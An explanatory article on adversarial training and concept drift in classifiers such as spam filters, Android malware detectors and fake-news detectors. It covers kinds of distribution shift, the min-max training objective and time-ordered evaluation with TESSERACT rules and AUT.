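# Do adversarially trained classifiers withstand concept drift and other non-malicious change?

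## Background: distribution change and adversarial training

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Spam filters sort mail into spam and legitimate messages, malware detectors sort files into malicious and harmless ones, and image classifiers name the object in a photograph. Engineers usually build classifiers by machine learning, in which an algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces the known answers to a collection of examples. The rule can fail on later inputs because people alter them to get a wrong answer, as spammers do, or because topics, software and habits change for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Adversarial training is meant to prepare a classifier for deliberate alteration. Concept drift, or drift, is change in the data over time, whatever its cause.

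A classifier works on features, which are measurable properties of the input, such as whether a message contains a certain word, which permissions an app requests, or how bright each pixel is. Together they form a list of numbers, $x$. The correct class is the label, $y$. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) writes the classifier as a function $f_\theta$ from inputs to labels, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the function. The function divides the space of possible inputs into regions with different labels, and the border between the regions is the decision boundary. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ gives bad answers a high score. Training searches for parameters that make the average loss on the training data small. Engineers then check the result on test data that they kept out of training.

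That check is informative about future inputs only if they resemble the old ones. The standard assumption is that training and test examples all come from one joint distribution $P(x,y)$, which gives the probability of every combination of features and label. Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, call this one of the most basic assumptions of machine learning and list ordinary cases that break it: musical tastes shift, web pages change structure when a popular tool for making them is updated, and a fixed camera records different pictures as the seasons change.

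Any claim that a classifier is robust depends on an assumption, stated or not, that limits how later data may differ from earlier data. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes a world in which all cats suddenly count as dogs and all dogs as cats. The pictures stay the same, so they would not reveal the change, and no training method could prepare a classifier for it.

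### Three kinds of distribution change

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

$P(x)$ describes how common each kind of input is, and $P(y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each label for a given input. $P(y)$ is the proportion of each class, and $P(x \mid y)$ describes what members of a class look like. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) compares the inconsistent terms in the literature and proposes definitions that each let one of these distributions change and hold another fixed.

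In covariate shift, the input distribution $P(x)$ changes but $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier that learns to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the classifier saw no cartoons in training.

Prior probability shift, also called label shift, is a change in the class proportions $P(y)$ while the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(x \mid y)$, stays the same. In *Machine Learning Q and AI*, Raschka describes a spam filter trained on mail that was half spam and then used on mail that is only 10 percent spam.

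Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label. For example, when psychiatrists revise the criteria for a mental illness, a patient with the same symptoms may receive a different diagnosis. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of tax law reform, after which the attributes that used to mark a compliant taxpayer may no longer do so.

Researchers who study data over time use a second pair of terms, "virtual" and "real" drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey, defines drift as any change in the joint distribution from one time to the next, $P_t(x,y) \neq P_{t+1}(x,y)$. Drift is called virtual when only $P(x)$ changes, because the correct decision boundary stays where it was, and real when $P(y \mid x)$ changes, which moves the boundary.

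Virtual drift can still make a classifier less accurate. The classifier learns the boundary only in the parts of the input space where it had examples, so its predictions are unreliable when later inputs fall elsewhere. One standard remedy weights each training example by the ratio of its probability in the new data to its probability in the old, so that examples resembling the new inputs count more. This requires no new labels, but it fails where the old probability was zero, because there are no training examples there to reweight.

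The terms "real drift" and "virtual drift" fit changes in class proportions badly. Suppose a word appears in 20 percent of spam and 2 percent of legitimate mail. If half of all mail is spam, a message with that word is spam with probability 0.91. If a tenth of all mail is spam, the probability is 0.53, even though nobody has changed how they write. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes that a prior probability shift can change $P(y \mid x)$. Yet *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) counts a change in class proportions as virtual drift, while Webb and colleagues give "prior probability shift" as another name for real drift. Calling such a change "virtual" is risky because the best cut-off between two overlapping classes moves when one of them becomes more common.

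Several of these changes can happen at once. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered such combinations rare and impossible to solve. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of Android malware over more than a decade, calls the combination hybrid drift and describes it as common, because programming interfaces evolve, harmless apps behave differently, and malware families appear and die out. The later view looks more realistic for long-running data of that sort. If so, a fall in accuracy over several years does not by itself show which part of the distribution changed.

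Drift also varies in speed and in how much of the data it affects. Webb and colleagues contrast a stock market crash, which changes the data almost at once, with a recession, which changes it slowly, and with seasons, which bring back old patterns. A new type of fraud may change the correct label for only a few transactions. None of these definitions includes the cause of the drift. Here, benign drift is drift that nobody produces to defeat the classifier, and adversarial drift comes from people who adapt their behaviour to avoid being caught, so it depends on the classifier in use.

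### The adversarial training objective

Adversarial training grew out of the discovery that very small, carefully chosen changes can make a classifier fail on inputs it would otherwise get right. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple explanation using a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If each of $n$ features shifts by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the most harmful direction, and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the total changes by $\epsilon m n$. Even when each shift is tiny, their combined effect grows with the number of features, and an image or a program may have many thousands.

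The now-standard statement of the defence comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is an alteration added to the input $x$, and the perturbation set $S$ contains the alterations considered during training. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst alteration in $S$. $\mathbb{E}$ averages this loss over examples from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that produced the training data, and the outer minimum is over the parameters $\theta$, which are chosen to make the average as small as possible. Ordinary training is the special case in which $S$ contains only $\delta = 0$, meaning no change.

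The size of $S$ is the budget. For images, researchers often let every pixel change by at most $\epsilon$. This would make little sense for malware, because arbitrarily changing the numbers that describe a file may not produce a description of any working program. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on Android malware detectors, keeps the same min-max formula, but its perturbation set consists of changes that preserve what the program does.

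Two gradient methods are common in the literature for finding alterations that raise a classifier's loss. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, shifts each feature by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss, in one step. PGD, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps and moves the input back to the nearest permitted point whenever a step leaves the perturbation set.

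A toy spam filter with two features illustrates one round of training. It computes the score $2x_1 - x_2$ and labels a message spam when the score is positive. One training message is spam with features (1, 0.5), so its score is 1.5. The budget is 0.3 per feature.

1. The training program attacks the message. The most harmful change lowers the first feature and raises the second, each by 0.3, and produces (0.7, 0.8) with a score of 0.6.
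2. The program keeps the label "spam" and computes the loss on the altered message. With the usual logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-\text{score}})$ for a spam message, it has risen from 0.20 to 0.44.
3. The program adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces this loss. After a step of size 1 they are about 2.25 and −0.72. The altered message now scores 1.0, and its loss is 0.31.
4. The program moves on to the next example and attacks it afresh, because the worst alteration depends on the current weights.

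Real systems process many examples at a time and take much smaller steps, but they do the work in the same order. For a linear classifier, the attack needs no search because the worst alteration always lowers the score for the correct class by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Training on altered examples is then equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty for large weights built into the loss. Some hardened classifiers (those produced by adversarial training or a related method) are trained with such a penalty instead of altered examples.

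Neural networks have no such shortcut, so an attack may miss the worst case. Mądry and colleagues checked this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended at different points with similar loss values, which suggests but does not prove that much worse alterations are hard to find by following gradients. The choice of attack also mattered, because networks trained against FGSM with a large budget learned to handle its narrow range of alterations and had no resistance to PGD.

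Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ordinary training reached 95.2 percent accuracy on unaltered test images. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3 percent on the same images and 45.8 percent under a 20-step PGD attack. Methods have improved since those 2017 results, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still describes adversarial training as the dominant defence, with leading versions adding synthetic training images or a penalty for answers that differ between an input and its altered copy.

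### What the objective covers

The formula does not require $\delta$ to come from an adversary. Suppose each later example is an old example plus some alteration inside $S$, with its label unchanged. The loss on the later example cannot exceed the inner maximum, which training has already reduced on average. Adversarial training would therefore cover benign drift of this form, even if nobody foresaw it.

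But the average is still over $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of the training period. The bound does not cover a new topic, a new malware family or a message that differs from all earlier ones by more than the budget. Goodfellow and colleagues contrasted adversarial training with ordinary data augmentation, in which engineers add transformed copies of images, such as shifted ones, because they expect similar images in the test set. Adversarial training instead uses inputs that are "unlikely to occur naturally". Experiments are needed to determine whether training on these inputs also helps with changes that do occur naturally.

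The method also assumes that an alteration inside the perturbation set leaves the true label unchanged. In the toy example, the program copied the label "spam" onto the altered message. This assumption is fairly safe for malware if the alterations preserve function, because a program that still steals passwords is still malware. It can fail for images. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Changing 20 pixels, which is within a limit that other researchers commonly use, turned a 3 into what people read as a 5, but classifiers that were too robust to such changes still labeled it a 3.

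Tramèr and colleagues then tested a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87 percent of test images if no pixel changed by more than 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered images within that limit so that people saw something different. The classifier agreed with human labellers on 60 percent of the images altered by an automated search and 12 percent of those altered by hand. The guarantee was sound, but it preserved the original label even when the alteration had made that label wrong.

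Real drift breaks the same assumption over time. If an input's correct label changes while the input stays the same, a classifier that keeps giving its old answer is wrong. Correcting it requires new labels, which adversarial training does not supply.

### Measuring performance

Most of the evidence consists of a few scores, all calculated from four counts. The table gives them for an invented spam filter on two batches of 1,000 messages. Both columns use the same filter, and only the share of spam differs.

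| | 100 spam messages | 500 spam messages |
|---|---|---|
| Spam marked as spam (true positives) | 80 | 400 |
| Spam let through (false negatives) | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate mail marked as spam (false positives) | 45 | 25 |
| Legitimate mail let through (true negatives) | 855 | 475 |

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of spam that the filter catches, 80 percent in both batches. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate mail that it wrongly marks as spam, 5 percent in both. Precision, the share of marked messages that are spam, is 64 percent in the first batch and 94 percent in the second. F1 combines precision $p$ and recall $r$ as $2pr/(p+r)$, so a high value requires both to be high. It rises from 0.71 in the first batch to 0.86 in the second, while accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, falls from 93.5 to 87.5 percent. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework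 for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* warns that accuracy, precision and F1 change with the class proportions even when the classifier has not changed. F1 can therefore rise or fall over several years for reasons unrelated to how well a classifier tells the classes apart.

Most classifiers produce a score and compare it with a threshold, and a stricter threshold lowers both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. False alarms do serious harm to security companies, so Bošanský and colleagues fix the false positive rate first and then compare true positive rates. Studies that span many years may also average a performance measure over successive test periods, as area under time (AUT) does.

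Clean performance means any of these scores on data that no one has altered for the test. Mail from a later year counts as clean, even if its senders were trying to get past the filters of their day. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack turns into errors. If an attacker rewrites the 80 spam messages that the filter caught in the first batch and 20 of them now get through, the rate is 25 percent. This rate can mislead if it is reported without clean performance, because a filter that caught only 10 spam messages and missed one of them after the attack would have a rate of 10 percent and still be the worse filter.

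The question is whether an adversarially trained classifier keeps its clean performance better than an ordinary one under benign drift. Some researchers think it does, because a classifier that can withstand the worst alterations should also withstand milder, natural ones. Others regard the two problems as largely separate, since the alterations used in training may look nothing like later natural changes. Some evidence also suggests that adversarial training can make a classifier more vulnerable to some natural changes.

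## How change made by an adversary differs from benign drift

Early spam filters lost accuracy soon after people began to use them, because spammers learned which words triggered the filters. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, argued that existing methods for handling concept drift could not solve this problem, because they allowed the data to change over time but not as "a function of the classifier itself".

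Dalvi and colleagues modelled the problem as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter is a naive Bayes classifier. It scores each word by how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores, and blocks a message whose total exceeds a threshold. If the filter would block a message $x$, the spammer looks for $x'$, the cheapest altered version that gets through. $W(x,x')$ is the cost of the alteration and $\Delta U$ is what the spammer gains when a message gets through. The spammer then sends

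$$A(x)=\begin{cases}x' & \text{if the filter blocks } x \text{ and } W(x,x')<\Delta U\\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Under this rule, the filter determines both whether the spammer alters the message and which alteration takes the least effort, so a different filter would lead to different mail.

The experiments used Ling-Spam, an archive of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. In one scenario, the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message. An ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before this attack and all 481 after it, while a filter that computed the spammer's best move in advance missed 93. In another scenario, the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, and the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages while the prepared one missed 164. These gains are large, but the simulated spammer exactly matched the assumptions built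 into the prepared filter. The filter was given the spammer's costs, and the spammer was programmed to treat the filter as an ordinary one.

### A counterfactual test of cause

We can distinguish adversarial change from benign drift by asking whether the data would have changed differently if the classifier had been different.

Against the toy spam filter described earlier, with the score $2x_1 - x_2$, a spammer who can shift each feature by 0.3 turns the message (1, 0.5) into (0.7, 0.8). Against a filter with the score $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, the same spammer would lower both features and send (0.7, 0.2). If a new mail program instead raises both features of every message by 0.3, the spam message becomes (1.3, 0.8) whichever filter is in use. Its score under the original filter rises from 1.5 to 1.8, so this change makes the message easier to catch.

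Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, test experimentally whether a deployed model's predictions cause drift. They call such drift "performative" and all other drift "intrinsic". Their method divides a feature's range into regions and gives every input in a region the same label, whether or not the label is correct. It swaps the labels after a set number of inputs, 1,000 by default. If inputs with a certain label become more or less common and the pattern follows the swaps, the predictions are probably influencing the data, because intrinsic drift would not be expected to follow the swaps.

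In simulations without performative drift, the method raised a false alarm in at most 20 percent of runs. It failed on credit card data in which only 0.172 percent of transactions were fraudulent, which is a serious weakness because attacks are often rare. Gower-Winter and colleagues also found no real dataset with known performative drift, so they had to simulate it. A security company using the method would have to misclassify some inputs deliberately, and nobody can run it on archived data. Most of the evidence on drift therefore can't answer the counterfactual question directly. The question still serves as a definition, but researchers have to infer the answer from indirect signs.

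Change that depends on a classifier is not always the work of an adversary. If a bank's model approves a certain kind of loan applicant, more people of that kind may apply. The editor of a legitimate newsletter may stop using the word "free" because filters keep blocking it. Both changes depend on a classifier, but neither comes from someone concealing malicious activity. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) describe adversarial drift as change that depends on the deployed classifier but also affects only the malicious class and is intended to defeat the classifier.

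### Direction, size and other differences

An attacker moves inputs towards the decision boundary. In a linear classifier, as noted earlier, shifting each of the $n$ features by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction changes the score by $\epsilon m n$. If each feature shifts up or down at random instead, and all weights have the same magnitude $m$, the typical change is only $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, which is 100 times smaller when there are 10,000 features. Benign drift can also move a score a long way, because related features tend to shift together, as the words of a new topic do, but it moves the score towards an error only by accident.

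Attackers are also limited in how much they can change an input, because it must still serve their purpose. As Dalvi and colleagues point out, a spammer will not edit a message so heavily that it no longer sells the product. Benign drift has no comparable limit, and a new programming interface can change thousands of features in an app whose developer has never thought about malware detectors.

In the model of Dalvi and colleagues, spam changes while legitimate mail and the proportion of spam stay the same. Once spammers add words typical of linguistics discussions, those words become weaker evidence that a message is legitimate. Adversarial drift can therefore be "real" drift, a change in $P(y \mid x)$, even though every altered message is still spam. Benign drift can affect both classes and their proportions. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, combined one archive of spam with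 his own legitimate mail from 2002 and estimated that the weekly share of spam ranged from about 67 to 99 percent.

The speed of a change does not reliably show whether an adversary caused it. Spammers can react quickly to a new filter, but ordinary fads can arise just as suddenly. Fawcett describes a flood of spam in April 2003 that advertised playing cards depicting "Iraq's Most Wanted" and soon subsided.

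The timing of a change relative to classifier updates is more informative. Dalvi and colleagues also simulated a game of many rounds, in which the spammer added innocent-looking words and the filter then learned to treat them as signs of spam. The spammer dropped the words until they began to look innocent again, then went back to using them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels and never settled. Christmas spam also brings back old words, but it does so at the same time each year, regardless of the filter.

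Finally, benign drift can change what a label means, as when a new tax law redefines compliance. Attacks usually don't, because the attacker needs the altered input to keep working, so altered malware is still malware. But attackers can cause a related problem, "data nullification", which Sethi and Kantardzic discuss. In this case, attackers learn enough about legitimate inputs to imitate them perfectly. The label "malicious" keeps its meaning, but the existing features no longer separate the classes, so retraining on those features cannot help.

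### Hard cases

When a new version of a phone's operating system changes how all apps request permissions, the drift is benign. Harmful and harmless apps both change, and they would have changed the same way whatever detector was in use. The drift is still benign if the manufacturer restricted a permission because malware was abusing it, since the manufacturer was reacting to the malware, not to the classifier. If malware authors then choose new functions because detectors overlook them, that choice is adversarial.

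A malware author who adds a function because it earns money also causes benign drift, since "benign" describes the reason for the change, not the author's character. The same function would be an adversarial change if the author had chosen it over an equally profitable one because the detector missed it.

Whether a spammer's switch to new products is adversarial also depends on the motive. Demand may have shifted, or filters may have made the old product hard to advertise. Researchers can at least count products and evasion tricks separately. Geoff Hulten of Microsoft compared two samples of Hotmail spam from about a year apart in this way, according to conference notes on an Apache Software Foundation wiki. Between 2003 and 2004, the share of spam for Viagra and similar products rose from 17 to 34 percent, the share for graphic pornography fell from 13 to 7 percent, and the average number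 of evasion tricks rose from 1.33 to 1.73. The tricks are clearly adversarial, but the change in products could be due to demand, filtering or both.

A political slogan that goes out of use after an election is the simplest case of benign drift. Its users have moved on to other subjects, and no classifier influenced them. The change would be adversarial if a website had been deleting posts that contained the slogan and its users had invented a substitute to avoid deletion.

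### Why spam and malware data mix both kinds

Fawcett gives two reasons why spam changes: products and scams come into fashion, and spammers are in an arms race with filters. Both can affect the same message, such as one that advertises a new product and breaks up its name with punctuation.

Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, came closest to applying the counterfactual test to real mail. They ran six releases of SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, on the same 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The releases dated from 2002 to 2009, and each contained new rules for particular tricks, so the researchers could compare how common a trick was before and after the filter began to detect it.

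Some spam tricks almost disappeared. Invalid Outlook message identifiers fell from 23 to 1 percent of spam, and subject lines in capitals from 13 to 1 percent. Illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1 to 5 percent. Of the six releases, the 2007 one did best on spam from 2006, matching more than 65 percent of it, but it matched less than 30 percent of spam from 2007.

We would expect this pattern if spammers were reacting to the filter, but it does not establish that they were. Developers write rules against tricks that are common at the time, and tricks at their peak would probably have become less common anyway. There is no record of what spammers would have done without the new release. Some spammers apparently did not react. In 2010 a substantial minority of messages still matched the older sets of rules best, and Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders were using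 old bulk-mail software.

Malware has a similar mixture of causes. Bošanský and colleagues, most of whom worked at the antivirus company Avast, describe three mechanisms that could make its drift partly predictable:

- **Inertia.** A malware family that is spreading rapidly in one period will probably go on spreading in the next.
- **Adoption.** When one group exploits a new vulnerability or finds a new way to make money, other groups learn of it and copy it.
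- **Adversarial adaptation.** Detection cuts into the authors' income, and many antivirus systems rely on simple patterns, so authors make small, cheap changes that break those patterns.

Only adversarial adaptation clearly depends on the classifier. A family can spread through inertia whatever detector is in use, although a detector that blocked it would slow its spread. Groups may copy a technique because it is profitable, because it evades detection, or both. Adversarial training simulates the small, easy changes of adversarial adaptation, but it does not predict which families will grow or which techniques will spread between groups.

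Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence about which part of the malware data changes. In *Is It Overkill?*, they studied about 32,000 malicious and 279,000 harmless Android apps from 2015 to 2021. They trained one detector on the first three months of data and never updated it. They retrained a second every month on the latest three months of data but kept the features chosen at the start. They retrained a third on the same schedule and also chose a new list of 20,000 features every month.

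The detector without updates declined, as expected. The two retrained detectors performed almost identically, even though the number of distinct features in the data grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million. The decline therefore came mainly from new patterns in features the detector already used, and completely new features mattered little. Chen and colleagues got the same result with Windows malware.

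This does not show who or what caused the new patterns. Chen and colleagues list "organic changes or adversarial adaptations" as possible causes without separating them. If ransomware starts writing to disk ten times as often, the same feature changes whether its author wanted to make it faster or disguise it. The people who compile a benchmark can also cause some of what looks like drift. Those who compiled the Windows data deliberately included harder-to-detect malware in the 2018 files, and performance fell by 17 percent after the first month of that year.

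### Fake-news detectors under both kinds of change

One way to separate the two kinds of change is to observe natural change and then add an artificial attack to the same data. Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019) did this in *Robust Fake News Detection Over Time and Attack*, using more than 158,000 articles that 48 news sources published over 40 weeks of 2018. A third of the sources were mainstream, a third unreliable and a third strongly biased, and each article took the label of its source. The detectors used 197 features, most of them topic-independent measures of writing style, emotion and complexity.

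Horne and colleagues trained the detectors on two weeks of articles and tested them on each later week. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen unreliable (or biased) article higher than a randomly chosen mainstream one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Over 38 weeks, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.87 for unreliable sources and from 0.87 to 0.83 for biased ones, a slower decline than they had expected. Weekly retraining recovered most or all of the loss, raising the AUC by up to 0.08 and 0.07 respectively. The AUC of a detector that used only the style of the article's text fell much further, from 0.94 to 0.74 for unreliable sources, so combining many kinds of features did much to slow the decline.

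They then simulated three attacks, each starting on April 1:

| Attack | What the hostile sources do | Effect on detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Mix sentences from mainstream articles into their own | The detector without retraining gets worse and stays worse; the retrained one drops, then recovers within weeks |
| Poisoning | Publish mainstream-like articles for one to eight weeks, so that the detector learns from misleading labels | Performance drops during the attack and recovers almost at once afterwards |
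| Blocking | Stop the detector's owner from collecting their articles for training | No loss for eight weeks, then a steep fall as the detector forgets the old examples |

In the heaviest evasion attack, the copied text was one and a half times as long as the original article. The retrained detectors in the table learned from the previous eight weeks of articles, which explains the delay before blocking took effect. Blocking did considerable damage even when only one source blocked, although that source had the most articles.

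In the study, retraining appeared to work well against both natural change and evasion, but the evasion attack was easy in that it never adapted to the detector. The hostile sources kept copying randomly chosen sentences after the detector was updated, and would have copied the same ones whatever detector was in use, so the attack fails the counterfactual test. A real adversary would look for a new way to evade the detector after each update, as the spammer did in the repeated game of Dalvi and colleagues. The study also tested only ordinary detectors, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training would have slowed the decline caused by natural change.

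### Whether a worst-case method needs to know the cause

A defender of adversarial training can reply that the cause of a change does not matter. The worst-case bound holds for any change that stays within the perturbation set and leaves the label correct, whether a spammer or a new mail program made it.

The cause of a change affects how likely it is to fall within the set of alterations used in training. Engineers can use an attacker's costs to decide which alterations to include, but they have no similar basis for anticipating the changes that a new operating system or an election will bring. Bošanský and colleagues warn that adversarial training may prepare a classifier for hypothetical malware that never appears, and in their experiments it predicted future malware poorly. If engineers alter only the malicious examples, following the model of Dalvi and colleagues, training also does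 not prepare the classifier for changes in legitimate ones.

Dalvi and colleagues made one small check on non-adversarial change. They trained the ordinary filter and the one prepared for an adversary on the linguistics mailing list, then tested both on a different collection, which contained spam and messages about conferences and jobs. Both did only marginally worse than filters trained on that collection. Since this was true of the ordinary filter too, the check gives no evidence that preparing for an adversary helped. The check also compared two collections rather than following one over time.

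The reply also treats future data as fixed, whereas real attackers will respond to the hardened classifier itself. Tests on archived data cannot capture this response. Spammers in 2005 wrote messages to get past the filters of 2005, and those messages stay the same whichever classifier a researcher trains on them today. If a hardened classifier does well on such mail, it has withstood changes aimed at other filters, which is useful evidence about drift but little evidence of how the classifier would fare once spammers began to study it.

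Finally, the right response to a change in the data depends on its cause. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) argues that a learning system must tell valid drift from malicious drift to decide whether to adapt. A malware detector should learn from harmless apps that start using a new interface, but learning from misleading examples planted by an attacker would help the attacker. Sethi and Kantardzic add that most drift detectors are designed on the assumption that nobody is trying to evade them, so an attacker who studies the detector may be able to change the data without setting off an alarm.

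## How to test a classifier on years of dated, labelled data

Researchers can use archived data to measure how a classifier trained on one year's data would have performed in later years, but not how attackers would respond to a new classifier. The result depends heavily on how they divide the data. In most machine learning experiments, researchers choose the test examples at random. If the data spans several years, this puts examples from every year in both the training set and the test set. The classifier is then tested only on periods it was trained on, so its score does not show the effect of drift.

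The error is especially large for malware, which comes in families of closely related programs. A random split usually puts at least one member of each family in the training set, but a detector in use also has to classify programs from families that appeared after it was trained. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) argued that this and similar mistakes had inflated published results for Android malware detection, where F1 scores reached 0.99.

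Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended that work to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They tested two detectors that use the same features: Drebin, a linear classifier, and DeepDrebin, a neural network. With random splits, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. When trained only on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years, they scored 0.47 and 0.36. Drift may not explain the whole gap, since with random splits the detectors also trained on data from five years instead of one.

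In a time-ordered test, researchers train the classifier on data from one period, then score it on each later month or year without further training. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) repeat this with later and later training cut-offs and arrange the scores in a grid, with a row for each cut-off and a column for each test period. Each row shows how one classifier's scores change over time, while the columns show whether a period is hard for every classifier or only for those trained long before it.

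### The TESSERACT rules

Kan and colleagues set three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every training example is older than every test example.
2. Within each test period, the malicious and harmless examples come from the same dates.
3. The test data contains malware in roughly the proportion that a detector would meet in use.

Breaking the second rule lets a detector learn to tell dates apart. If the harmless apps are newer than the malicious ones, the detector can learn to treat a call to a recently added programming interface as a sign that an app is harmless. This does not always inflate the detector's score. When Kan and colleagues took the two classes from different dates, Drebin's F1 was only 0.30.

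The third rule matters because F1 changes with the class proportions. One version of DeepDrebin had an F1 of 0.39 when 10 percent of the test apps were malicious and 0.84 when 90 percent were. Kan and colleagues chose 10 percent as a rough average of several estimates for Android, and advise other researchers to check the current figure for their own field.

### AUT and A-AUT

A time-ordered test produces a series of scores. Area under time, or AUT, condenses them into one number. If $P_k$ is the score in test period $k$ and there are $N$ periods of equal length, then

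$$\mathrm{AUT}(P,N)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{P_k+P_{k+1}}{2}$$

The AUT formula averages each pair of neighbouring scores and then averages the results. For F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, the pairs average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.45, so the AUT is about 0.62. A classifier that always scored 1 would have an AUT of 1.

A classifier that scored 0.62 in all four periods would also have an AUT of 0.62, despite not declining at all. This makes it hard to judge hardened classifiers by AUT alone, because they often start with lower clean performance. A lower start and a slower decline can also occur together for reasons unrelated to hardening. Holzinger and Colletti found that the networks with the highest accuracy within the training period tended to lose it fastest, while pretrained networks with frozen internal parameters started lower and declined more gradually. Researchers therefore need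 to publish the score for each period as well as the AUT.

The length of the test can also change the ranking. Over 48 months, Drebin and DeepDrebin had almost the same AUT, 0.50 and 0.49. DeepDrebin scored higher in the second year (0.55 to 0.51) and lower in the third (0.35 to 0.39). DeepDrebin, a neural network, had looked more durable in the shorter 2018 study, but Kan and colleagues withdrew that conclusion after the longer test.

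AUT also gives every period the same weight, however few examples it contains. One Android dataset has only 75 apps for December 2016, and leaving out that month raises one detector's average yearly AUT from 0.46 to 0.49. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of Windows malware detectors, cites this equal weighting as its reason for using a different measure.

Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) give that example in *Beyond the TESSERACT*. They also describe a problem they call temporal luck, in which a detector may do well because the chosen training year was unusually informative or because the data changed little the following year. To address this, they propose average area under time (A-AUT). Researchers train a fresh copy of the detector on each successive period, compute its AUT on the period that follows, and report the mean and standard deviation. The table gives AUTs based on F1 for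 three detectors on Transcendent, a collection of Android apps. The MalScan detector analyses the network of calls between an app's functions.

| Training year and test year | Drebin | DeepDrebin | MalScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, 2015 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 2015, 2016 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| 2016, 2017 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 2017, 2018 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Mean (A-AUT) | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
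| Standard deviation | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Testing on only the last split would have ranked MalScan first. A-AUT avoids that mistake, but it can't reliably rank classifiers with close scores. With four splits, Drebin's lead of 0.02 over DeepDrebin is too small to mean much. Scores from different datasets also aren't comparable. On APIGraph, another Android collection that covers the same years and follows the TESSERACT rules, Drebin's mean was 0.88.

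### Controls for crediting a gain to hardening

If a hardened classifier has a higher AUT than an ordinary one, the difference may have nothing to do with preparing for an adversary. Researchers need several controls to find out.

The ordinary classifier needs equally well-tuned regularisation, meaning anything in training that discourages extreme rules, such as a penalty for large weights. For a linear classifier, as explained earlier, adversarial training amounts to such a penalty. If the ordinary classifier has no penalty or a badly chosen one, researchers may credit the simulated adversary with a benefit that any sensible penalty would have brought. Other tuning can matter as much. Kan and colleagues raised DeepDrebin's 48-month AUT from 0.49 to 0.53 by increasing the share of malware in its training data from 10 to 20 percent. A hardened detector that beat the untuned version by 0.04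 would therefore have done no better than this change to the training data.

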